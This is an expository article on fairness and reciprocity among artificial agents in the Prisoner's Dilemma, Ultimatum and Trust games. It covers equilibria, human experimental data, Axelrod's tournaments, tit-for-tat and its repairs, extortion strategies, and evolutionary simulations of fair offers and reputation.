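# Fairness and Reciprocity Among Artificial Agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ultimatum and Trust Games

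## The three games and what it would mean to resolve them

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Much of it concerns mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller both gain from a sale but want different prices. Three mixed-motive games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Trust Game and the Ultimatum Game, have become the standard laboratory models of cooperation and fairness. In each game, players who care only about their own payoff and reason correctly end up with an outcome that is wasteful or very unequal.

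People who play these games for real money often return favours, punish cheating and turn down offers they find insulting, even when this loses them money. Researchers have since had artificial agents, from fixed programs a few lines long to large language models, play the same games to find out whether such norms work for them too.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator earns S. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the usual conditions as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Together, these make mutual cooperation the outcome with the largest total payoff. Common values are T = 5, R = 3,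 P = 1 and S = 0.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 1 point by defecting and none by cooperating. Defecting is a strictly dominant action because it earns Row more whatever Column does. The same is true for Column, so both defect and earn 2 points between them, when they could have earned 6 by cooperating.

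Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which pays 3 each, but either could gain 2 more by defecting alone. Any mixed-motive game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a binding promise by one player to cooperate if and only if the other does would lead both to cooperate, because the other player would then choose between a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. More information would not help. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that both players already know everything relevant, and that each wants to defect whatever the other says.

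### The Trust Game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. An investor and a trustee each start with 10 dollars. The investor may send any part of the 10 dollars to the trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then decides how much, if any, to send back.

Backward induction solves a game played in steps by working out the last move first, then the move before it. The trustee moves last and loses every dollar they return, so a self-interested trustee returns nothing. An investor who foresees this sends nothing. Each player keeps their 10 dollars, and together they forgo the 20 dollars that full trust would have added.

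The waste is like that of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only the trustee is tempted. An investor would send all 10 dollars to a trustee who was going to return half of the resulting 30, since that leaves the investor with 15 and the trustee with 25. The trustee would willingly promise to do so, but keeping the promise costs 15 dollars when the investor has nothing left to offer in exchange, so the promise is not credible.

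*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-by-two version of the Trust Game that makes the asymmetry easy to see. The trustee does better by keeping the money whatever the investor does. The investor earns 10 by investing and 6 by holding back if the trustee shares, but 0 by investing and 4 by holding back if the trustee doesn't. Refusing to invest is therefore the right choice only once the investor has ruled out a generous trustee, whereas a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can defect without considering the partner.

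### The Ultimatum Game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say 10 dollars. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. By backward induction, the responder accepts one dollar because it is better than nothing, and the proposer, knowing this, offers one dollar and keeps nine.

Nash equilibrium alone does not single out that result. If a responder is set on refusing anything under 5 dollars and the proposer offers exactly 5, neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true if the threshold and the offer are both 3 dollars, or both 8. But the responder's threat is empty, because refusing an offer of 2 dollars, for example, would cost the responder 2 dollars. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must remain a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game, which rules out empty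 threats and therefore the even split. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, reduce the game to one high and one low offer and find a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players offer the low amount and accept anything.

In that solution, the players receive all 10 dollars, but one of them gets 9. The problem in the Ultimatum Game is therefore how to divide the money, and refusing a low offer wastes it. A responder who refuses 2 dollars destroys all 10. Refusal can serve as a punishment because it costs the proposer 8 dollars and the responder only 2. But a norm of refusing low offers can make the division fairer and the total smaller at the same time, which a norm of cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot do.

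### How people play

People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, according to the meta-analytic figure that Affonso (2026) uses as a benchmark for language models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Two strangers who each cooperate with that probability will both do so in about one game in seven. At the payoffs above, they earn roughly 2 points each on average, halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so people do better than the equilibrium but are far from removing the dilemma.

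Average cooperation also varies with the payoffs, and researchers disagree about which payoffs matter. Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that risk, meaning what a player loses by cooperating alone, best explained the differences between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues repeated the analysis using only games that meet both conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the effect of risk disappeared. In their own experiments, with 1,993 participants, the only consistent result was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays more relative to mutual defection. A purely self-interested player would ignore that ratio, because defection is dominant whatever its value. An artificial agent's cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs.

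*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 Ultimatum Game results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4 per cent of the sum on average, and responders refused 16.2 per cent of offers, leaving both players with nothing. Average offers varied widely between studies, with 26 per cent in one small study in Peru and 51 per cent in one in Japan. Responders' behaviour differed systematically across regions, but proposers' behaviour did not. Higher stakes lowered the refusal rate but barely changed the share offered.

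Generous offers are weak evidence of generosity. According to Nowak and colleagues, about half of responders reject offers below 30 per cent. A proposer who offers 2 dollars out of 10 can therefore expect to earn about 4 dollars on average, while one who offers 4 dollars keeps 6 if the responder accepts. A selfish proposer who anticipated this accurately would offer about as much as people actually do. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of this and a related game, also distinguishes a wish to be fair from a fear of rejection. Rejections are harder to explain, because a responder who rejects an offer in a game played once earns nothing by doing so.

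Investors in Berg and colleagues' first Trust Game experiment departed far from the prediction: 30 of 32 sent money, 5.16 dollars on average (Futility Closet, *The Trust Game*, 2021). Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) later gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The usual summary, which Affonso also adopts, is that investors send about half of what they have and trustees return about 37 per cent of the tripled amount. Investors break even at one third, so an investor who sends 5 dollars gets back about 5.55, and the trustee keeps nearly all of the 10 dollars that the investment creates. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that investors lost money on average in Berg and colleagues' 1995 study and in many later ones. Johnson and Mislin also found that the amount people send depends significantly on whether the counterpart is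 simulated, which bears directly on artificial agents.

### Where a norm can sit

The simplest way to make an artificial agent refuse an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 is to write the refusal into its strategy, the rule that determines its next move from what has happened so far. In Nowak and colleagues' simulations, each player consists of two numbers, the share it offers and the smallest share it accepts. A player whose second number is 0.4 rejects an offer of 0.2 without any resentment or sense of justice. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known rule of this sort is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. This is direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. Writing a norm into the strategy doesn't change the payoffs, so an agent that is free to revise its strategy will keep the norm only while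 it benefits from doing so.

Alternatively, the programmer can change the agent's preferences. Inequity aversion is a preference against unequal payoffs, whether the agent is behind or ahead. An agent that subtracts more than two points from its payoff for being five points ahead will answer cooperation with cooperation, because defecting for 5 is now worth less to it than cooperating for 3. For such agents the Prisoner's Dilemma is no longer a dilemma, but mutual defection remains a bad equilibrium, because the payoffs there are already equal and neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate.

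A norm can also exist in a population's shared rules for judging others, rather than in any single agent. Indirect reciprocity, treating a partner according to how that partner has treated others, requires some record of past conduct and some agreement on how to judge it. If the population faults a player for defecting against a known cheat, punishing cheats becomes dangerous and players stop doing it. To excuse the defection, everyone needs to know that the partner was a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues note that a player who always cooperates, even with cheats, is also a free rider, because that player leaves punishment to others.

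An observer can't tell from a single refusal whether it came from a fixed threshold, a dislike of inequality or concern for reputation. An anonymous game played once partly separates these explanations, since an agent that refuses only to influence later offers has no reason to refuse there. People do refuse in such games, which suggests that their refusals come from preferences. Nowak and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people are so used to dealing with each other repeatedly that they don't grasp that the game happens only once.

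### What counts as resolving a game

At a minimum, resolving a game requires that a cooperative equilibrium exist. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has none. If the continuation probability δ, the chance that the game goes on for another round, is high enough, cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a player who defects today loses the partner's cooperation later. Tewolde and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind, which covers any outcome of a one-shot game that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of that game. If the players can repeat the game, see each other's reputations, delegate to a mediator or sign contracts, the payoffs of the better outcome become attainable in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game.

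A stricter test is whether agents reach the cooperative equilibrium, since defecting in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and a theorem about what is possible does not establish which one the players will find. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish reaching cooperation from sustaining it, and regard reaching it as often the harder problem, because agents who already cooperate know from experience that it works, while agents who do not must imagine the better arrangement or find it by chance. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, does not guarantee that agents will reach cooperation. A naive learner treats the other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings, and in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma such learners tend to settle on defection because it brings more reward whatever the partner does.

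To last, cooperation among agents has to survive exploiters, who take what cooperators give and return nothing, and selection, in which designers or users copy whatever earns most. The usual model of selection is replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than the population's average become more common. Let x be the share of cooperators in a population whose members meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. A cooperator earns 3x on average. A defector earns 5x from cooperators and 1 − x from other defectors, or 1 + 4x in all. The defector's advantage is therefore 1 + x, which is positive for every x. The share of cooperators falls towards zero at the rate x(1 − x)(1 + x), whether it starts at 99 per cent or 10. A cooperative norm can survive selection only if it changes who meets whom, what they know about each other or what they earn.

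In the Ultimatum Game, an agreement that wastes nothing is available from the start, so the tests should apply instead to a fair division that responders seldom have to defend by refusing offers. That division must exist, be reachable and survive. A population that splits evenly only after rejecting a third of all offers has lost a large share of the available payoff.

### Cooperative AI as a research programme

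Around 2020, AI researchers began to group these questions under the name "cooperative AI". Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wrote a paper on them for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They complained that the field's famous multi-agent successes, in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, came from two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have nothing to cooperate about. By their rough count, machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers directed 10 to 15 per cent of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, against 2 per cent for economics papers. They wanted more work on mixed motives, where trust and commitment become problems, and they used the Prisoner's Dilemma as their main example of a failure of commitment. They also wanted to study how gains are divided, because a group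 that thinks its shares unfair may stop cooperating. The programme takes each agent's basic preferences as given and asks how agents serving different people can do better together, unlike research on making one agent want what its owner wants. A 2021 commentary in *Nature*, summarised by the University of Waterloo, repeated the case for a wider audience and called for AI researchers to work with psychologists, economists and political scientists. The experiments are much older than the name, and Tewolde and colleagues trace them to the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1980.

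## Tit-for-tat and the Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments

### Axelrod's two tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had published on game theory to write computer programs that would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. He thought laboratory experiments had revealed little about how to play well, because nearly all the participants were seeing the game for the first time. As Axelrod (1984) recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, each of the fourteen entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the highest average score won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

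Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, which won with an average score of 504. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, or at least not until the last couple of moves. The eight nice entries took the top eight places, averaging between 472 and 504, and the best of the others averaged 401.

An entry called JOSS shows why greedy strategies did so badly. JOSS played tit-for-tat, except that it answered one in ten of its partner's cooperative moves with a defection. In one match against tit-for-tat, it did this on move 6, and the two programs then took turns retaliating. Another unprovoked defection, on move 25, left both of them defecting for the remaining 175 moves. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, but steady cooperation would have given each program 600.

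Axelrod sent out a detailed analysis of the first round and called for a second, which drew 62 entries from six countries, many from computer hobbyists. This time nobody knew when a match would end. Under the rules, each move had a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, and Axelrod used that probability to draw a set of match lengths averaging 151 moves. Although every entrant knew that tit-for-tat had won before, only Rapoport submitted it, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen entries were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

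Axelrod credited the result to four properties. Tit-for-tat was nice, so it started no needless conflicts. It retaliated at once, which made exploiting it unprofitable. It forgave after a single retaliation, so cooperation could resume. It was also clear enough for a partner to see that cooperating was the best reply. A more forgiving rule, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because some programs exploited it by defecting on every other move without triggering its retaliation.

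Axelrod also simulated a long series of tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. The only top-fifteen entry that was not nice, HARRINGTON, spread for about 200 generations and then died out along with the weak programs it had been exploiting. After 1,000 generations, tit-for-tat was the most common program and was still growing faster than any other.

### How much depended on the entrants

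Axelrod proved that no strategy is best against every partner when players give enough weight to future payoffs. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect from the start, but the best reply to a player who answers a single defection by defecting forever is never to defect. Winning a tournament therefore depends partly on the other entrants.

Tit-for-tat's win in the first tournament depended heavily on one other entry, DOWNING. DOWNING estimated how its partner responded to its moves, but it started from the assumption that the partner would not respond at all, so it defected on the first two moves. Tit-for-tat's replies led DOWNING to cooperate, and tit-for-tat scored 597 against it. Six of the other seven nice entries scored between 158 and 309 against DOWNING. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the tournament's score table. If DOWNING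 is removed from that table, the third-placed entry wins with an average of 509, against 498 for tit-for-tat.

Rapoport and colleagues (Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat) changed the format instead. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the group winners to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible splits. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, while two other nice entries won 30 and 25 per cent. The gap is less serious than it sounds, because a 5-point difference decides the final among nice programs. Both of those entries beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, which is the score when a program cooperates for 198 moves and then defects twice. Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won, and tit-for-tat came last because it can never outscore a partner. This objection is weaker, because counting wins turns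 a mixed-motive game into pure conflict.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat that stops cooperating with partners that seem random or hostile, won 31 per cent, so different random numbers could easily have given Axelrod a different winner. The field was also unusually cooperative, with programs cooperating on 75 per cent of moves, and many entrants had designed their programs to work well with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues added 209 later strategies, Borufsen's was the highest-placed original entry, at 16th out of 272. Most of the strategies above it had been trained by optimisation algorithms. These trained strategies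 cooperated with each other and, against Axelrod's advice, exploited weaker opponents.

### How much the future has to count

The conditions under which tit-for-tat holds do not depend on any tournament. Suppose that your partner plays tit-for-tat and that the game continues after each round with probability δ. If you always cooperate, you earn 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If you always defect, you earn 5 once and then 1 for as long as the game lasts, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

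3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

There is a subtler way to cheat. You can defect once, take your punishment while cooperating, and then carry on as before. This earns 5 and then 0 in two rounds that would otherwise have paid 3 and 3. The cheat gains nothing when

3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 2/3.

Repeating the trick by defecting on every other move leads to the same threshold. At δ = 0.6, for example, permanent defection earns 6.5 points and steady cooperation 7.5, but alternating earns about 7.8. Axelrod showed that no other strategies need checking, because tit-for-tat remembers only one move, so repeating one of these short patterns is always a best reply to it. The thresholds are not very demanding, since they correspond to games that last two and three rounds on average. In Axelrod's second tournament δ was 0.99654.

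A lone player of tit-for-tat still cannot spread among players who always defect. With δ = 0.9, defectors earn 10 points from each other, while the newcomer earns only 9 because it gets one point less in the first round. But two players of tit-for-tat earn 30 from each other. If p is the share of a newcomer's games that are with another newcomer, tit-for-tat does better than defection when 30p + 9(1 − p) is more than 10, or when p exceeds about 5 per cent. So although selection drives out cooperators in one-shot games whatever their share, repetition lets them spread if the first few meet each other often enough.

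### Too many equilibria, and none with a known last round

Tit-for-tat is one of many strategies that can support an equilibrium. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) states the folk theorem that a long enough game can sustain any average payoffs it can produce, as long as both players get more than they would from mutual defection. To sustain such payoffs, the players follow an agreed sequence of moves, and if either departs from it, both defect from then on. A player who departs gains a few points once but earns less in every later round.

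This argument holds even if the agreed sequence is a bad one. The players could cooperate in only one round out of ten, which gives them an average of 1.2 points each instead of 3. The sequence can also be very unfair. If Row cooperates in every round while Column alternates between cooperating and defecting, Row averages 1.5 points and Column 4. With δ = 0.9 this is an equilibrium, because Row's only alternative is to trigger permanent defection at 1 point a round.

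Agents that learn by self-interested trial and error tend to settle into bad equilibria. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, gave pairs of simulated learners random starting strategies and let each keep any small change that raised its own payoff. Cooperating cost 1 point and gave the partner 2. Only about 6 per cent of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection.

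If both players know which round is the last, the cooperative equilibria disappear. A defection in round 200 has no later consequences, so both players defect there. Since nothing they do in round 199 can change that, they defect in round 199 too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. The two entries in Axelrod's first tournament that defected on the last two moves followed this argument for two steps. A partner who expects this should defect in round 198. Hardly any of the experts went further, which made them better off, and researchers have since looked for the same restraint in language models. Axelrod made the end unpredictable in his second tournament, which removes the first step of the argument.

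### What one mistake does

The δ thresholds assume that players always make the move they intend. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and have been cooperating, and A defects by accident. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They continue to take turns defecting, so each alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round.

The pattern lasts until there is another mistake, and it then matters who makes it. If the player who was about to retaliate cooperates by accident, both are back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, both then copy a defection and are stuck in mutual defection at 1 point a round, until a further mistake returns them to taking turns. So either player's mistake ends mutual cooperation, but only one player's mistake can restore it. Over a very long game the pair spend a quarter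 of their time in mutual cooperation, half of it taking turns and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average payoff is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two players who tossed a coin for every move would earn the same. Making mistakes rarer helps in a game so short that a mistake is unlikely, but not in the long run, because it lengthens the bad spells as much as the good ones.

A patient player would not even want to retaliate against an accidental defection. With δ = 0.9, retaliating starts an alternating series of 5s and 0s worth about 26 points, while letting the defection pass restores a series of 3s worth 30. Tit-for-tat then relies on a threat that the player would rather not carry out, which subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out. Knight and colleagues saw the practical effect when they reran the second tournament with 1 per cent of moves reversed. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65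 per cent, and tit-for-tat lost first place.

### Two repairs

Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation but leaves a fraction g of defections unpunished. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points, then loses 3 to the punishment with probability 1 − g. If the players are very patient, the defection brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most one third. Knight and colleagues list this rate for the standard payoffs. The limit is higher when cooperating requires a smaller sacrifice. For example, if a player gives up 1 point to give the partner 3, the limit is two thirds. With g at one third, an accidental defection leads to two rounds of retaliation on average before one player forgives.

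Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. After A's accidental defection, A has earned 5 and defects again, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch, so cooperation resumes after one round of mutual defection. The rule does poorly against a player who always defects, because it cooperates every other round and averages half a point while the defector averages 3. At the standard payoffs, it also narrowly fails to deter defection. A defection earns 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of mutual cooperation, and the larger payoff comes first. If mutual cooperation earned slightly more, the rule would deter defection among patient players.

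These are all memory-one strategies, so four probabilities describe each one completely. The table gives each strategy's chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, with its own move listed first. It also gives what two copies of the strategy earn per round when they play each other in a very long game with rare mistakes.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only it cooperated | Only it defected | Both defected | Payoff against a copy |
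|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | about 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 3 |
| Extortion with χ = 2 | 8/9 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | about 1 |

### Extortion

The last row of the table belongs to a family of strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012, after decades of research on the game. They proved that a memory-one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. An extortion strategy uses this to claim a multiple of the partner's gain over mutual defection:

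own payoff − 1 = χ × (partner's payoff − 1).

A strategy with an extortion factor of χ = 1 forces the two players to earn the same, and tit-for-tat is one such strategy, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes.

When χ = 2 and the partner always cooperates, the extorter defects with probability 1/9 after mutual cooperation and returns to cooperating with probability 1/3 after defecting alone. In the long run it therefore cooperates three quarters of the time. The partner averages ¾ × 3 = 2.25, and the extorter averages ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 5 = 3.5. Their gains over mutual defection are 1.25 and 2.5, so the extorter gains χ times as much as the partner. The partner cannot do better, because defecting more often lowers both payoffs, and a partner who always defects ends up with 1. The partner is in much the same position as a responder in the Ultimatum Game choosing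 between a third of the surplus and nothing. A player who adjusts its strategy purely for its own gain will give in, so extortion is a serious possibility among learning agents.

Two extorters, however, do badly against each other. Each tries to gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so they earn 1 each. Once extorters are common, they mostly play one another, while a newcomer who always cooperates earns 2.25 from every extorter it meets. Extortion can therefore spread while it is rare and has cooperators to exploit, but it cannot take over. The tournament results are consistent with this. When Knight and colleagues added a set of strategies of the Press and Dyson type to Axelrod's second field, their ranks varied widely. One of them won, but it was a generous strategy that leaves its partner the larger share when cooperation breaks down.

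### Judging the partner's motives

Generous tit-for-tat forgives the same fraction of defections whoever commits them. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that tries to work out whether a defection was a mistake, a justified retaliation or plain selfishness. This agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, has preferences instead of a fixed rule. In a two-player game it maximises

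own payoff + B × partner's payoff,

where B is the probability it assigns to the partner having these same preferences. B starts at 0.5. Suppose that the agent can pay 1 point to give its partner 3. Paying is worthwhile when 3B is more than 1, so the agent begins by cooperating and stops if B falls below a third.

After each move, the agent updates B by Bayes' rule, comparing how likely each type of player would have been to make that move, allowing for accidents. A partner's refusal to help is strong evidence of selfishness if the partner had no grievance, but weak evidence if the agent had just refused to help the partner. To tell selfishness from retaliation, the agent also has to estimate what its partner believes about it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs by giving each pair of players one common set of beliefs, based on what both have seen.

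The Bayesian Reciprocator competed against other strategies in simulated evolution. In one set of simulations no two rounds had the same payoffs or options, so a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat could not be applied. In populations of ten, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type once pairs met for three or more rounds. In nine-round games it outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30 per cent of moves were mistakes. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it faced tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and an extortion strategy, among others. The fixed cooperative strategies collapsed once more than 10 per cent of moves were mistakes, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still came out ahead at two to three times that rate.

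These tests were easier for the agent because its list of possible types included every type in the simulation, and it knew how often players make mistakes. It therefore never met an unfamiliar type of partner. The agent is also less tolerant of misperception. When agents judge each other by watching dealings with third parties, selfish players take over once about 7.5 per cent of observations are wrong. The agent is also generous only to its own kind. If it were certain that its partner was an unconditional altruist, it would set B to zero and take whatever the partner gave, which few people would call fair.

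### Evolution in large populations

Nowak tested whether evolution alone would lead players with simple strategies to the good equilibria. In his simulations, each member of a population plays an infinitely repeated game with a random partner. Each then either switches to a random new strategy, with probability μ, or compares itself with a randomly chosen member and tends to copy that member if it earned more. With 100 players and μ at 0.01 per cent, payoffs stayed low in many Prisoner's Dilemmas. With 1,000 players and μ at 1 per cent, memory-one strategies reached the highest possible payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma tested. Players who remembered two rounds also did so in three other types of game. In the largest populations, cooperation survived even when the helper lost 99.7 per cent of what the partner gained.

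Cooperation in these simulations usually ends because strategies stop punishing defection. When everybody cooperates, there is no penalty for failing to punish, so the population drifts towards unconditional cooperation until defectors can invade. In a large population, new strategies appear often enough to maintain variety, which slows the drift. They also shorten the periods of defection, because strategies similar to tit-for-tat keep appearing among the defectors and eventually form a cluster large enough to spread.

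The result also depends on how the simulations are set up. If μ is too high, random strategies outweigh selection. The new strategies must often include probabilities close to 0 or 1, like tit-for-tat's. When Nowak drew these probabilities evenly from the whole range, the process worked much less well. Most of the simulations also assume a game that never ends and a mistake rate of about one move in 10,000.

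That last figure makes it hard to compare Nowak's result with the Bayesian Reciprocator's, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues obtained with players who made mistakes far more often. But the team ran its Prisoner's Dilemma comparison with 100 players and almost no new strategies, close to the conditions in which Nowak found that simple reciprocity does badly. Population size and the scarcity of new strategies may therefore explain part of the Bayesian Reciprocator's lead over the fixed rules. Nobody has yet tested the two approaches under the same conditions.

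## Evolving and learning players in the Ultimatum and Trust Games

Evolution can lead players with simple strategies to cooperate if they meet the same partner repeatedly. Nowak and colleagues found that it can also produce fair offers in the Ultimatum Game among players who may never meet twice, but only if proposers can learn something about a responder's past behaviour.

### Why low offers win among strangers

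Suppose two players divide a sum of 1, and the proposer can offer only 0.4 or 0.1. Selfish players offer 0.1 and accept either offer. Mild players offer 0.4 and accept either offer. Fair players offer 0.4 and refuse 0.1. A fourth strategy, offering 0.1 but refusing it, never earns more than the selfish one and soon disappears. The table shows what the row player earns from two games against the column player, one in each role.

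| | Against selfish | Against mild | Against fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| **Mild** | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| **Fair** | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

For example, a selfish player paired with a mild player keeps 0.9 as proposer and receives 0.4 as responder, for a total of 1.3. A fair player refuses the selfish player's offer, so the selfish player gets only the 0.4 it receives as responder.

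A population of fair players resists selfish newcomers until mild players become common. A lone selfish newcomer among fair players earns 0.4 while everyone else earns 1, and in a population of only selfish and fair players, the fair ones do better as long as they make up more than 40 per cent. When nobody makes low offers, mild and fair players earn the same, so their shares drift at random. When a few selfish players appear, mild players do slightly better than fair ones because they accept the 0.1 that fair players refuse. Once mild players exceed two thirds of the population, a selfish newcomer earns more than 1 and can spread.

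Selfish players then take over permanently, because in a selfish population a mild newcomer earns 0.7 and a fair one 0.6, too little for either to spread. Unconditional cooperators allow defectors to invade in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in much the same way.

### What a little information changes

Now suppose that proposers who usually offer 0.4 sometimes find out that a responder accepts low offers, and then offer less. On average they offer such responders 0.3.

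| | Against selfish | Against mild | Against fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| **Mild** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Fair** | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1 |

Mild players now earn less because of their reputation. In a fair population, a mild newcomer earns 0.9 while the others earn 1, so the drift that let selfish players in no longer happens. Fair players do better than mild ones as long as selfish players make up less than half of the population. A fair population would still be protected if proposers lowered their offers by only 0.01 on average, but fair players would then do better than mild ones only while fewer than one player in eleven was selfish.

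A selfish population is also stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix of players. But a fair population is harder to overturn. In a population of only selfish and fair players, the fair ones now need to make up just over 30 per cent to take over, while the selfish ones need more than 70. Nowak and colleagues therefore expect fair play to replace selfish play in the long run if random events keep disturbing the population.

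Fair play wins here because proposers are opportunists who make low offers to responders they know will accept them. If proposers offered 0.4 to everyone regardless of what they knew, responders would lose nothing by being willing to accept less. De Silva and Sigmund (2010), in *Public Good Games with Incentives*, make the general point that reputation works only if people are ready to exploit those who let them.

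They also point out that if everyone offers 0.4, nobody can find out who would accept 0.1. De Silva and Sigmund fill this gap in the argument by assuming that players who mean to make the high offer occasionally make the low one by mistake. The responder's reaction then shows whether it accepts low offers. If everyone hears about every low offer that a responder accepts, refusing is worthwhile when the chance of playing another round is more than a quarter, which is the low offer divided by the high one.

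### The full simulation

In the full game, offers and thresholds can take any value from 0 to 1. Nowak and colleagues simulated a population of 100, in which each player proposed about 50 times per generation and responded as often. Players had offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and the offspring copied their parent's offer and threshold with a random change of at most 0.005.

A fraction w of the population heard about each accepted offer. A proposer offered the smaller of its usual amount and the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted. About one time in ten, it tested the responder by offering up to 0.1 less than its usual amount.

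When w was zero, offers and thresholds averaged over 100,000 generations were slightly above zero, because new variants kept appearing and the best reply to a mixed population is to offer a little more. As w increased, both averages rose towards one half, with thresholds slightly below offers. Playing more games per generation also made the outcome fairer.

The even split depends partly on a rule, imposed by Nowak and colleagues, that no player could demand more as a responder than it kept for itself as a proposer. Without this rule, they note, good information would push offers up to almost the whole sum, because a responder whose threshold is known is in effect the one making the offer. Information about responders therefore gives them bargaining power, and the rule kept offers from rising past one half.

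People seem to understand the value of a reputation for refusing low offers. De Silva and Sigmund describe a 2003 experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, in which responders demanded significantly more when they knew that future proposers would see their decisions.

### Trust needs a record too

De Silva and Sigmund applied the same method to a Trust Game with all-or-nothing choices. For example, an investor can send 10 dollars, which become 30, and the trustee can return 15 or nothing. Each player takes both roles equally often, and strategies that earn more become more common.

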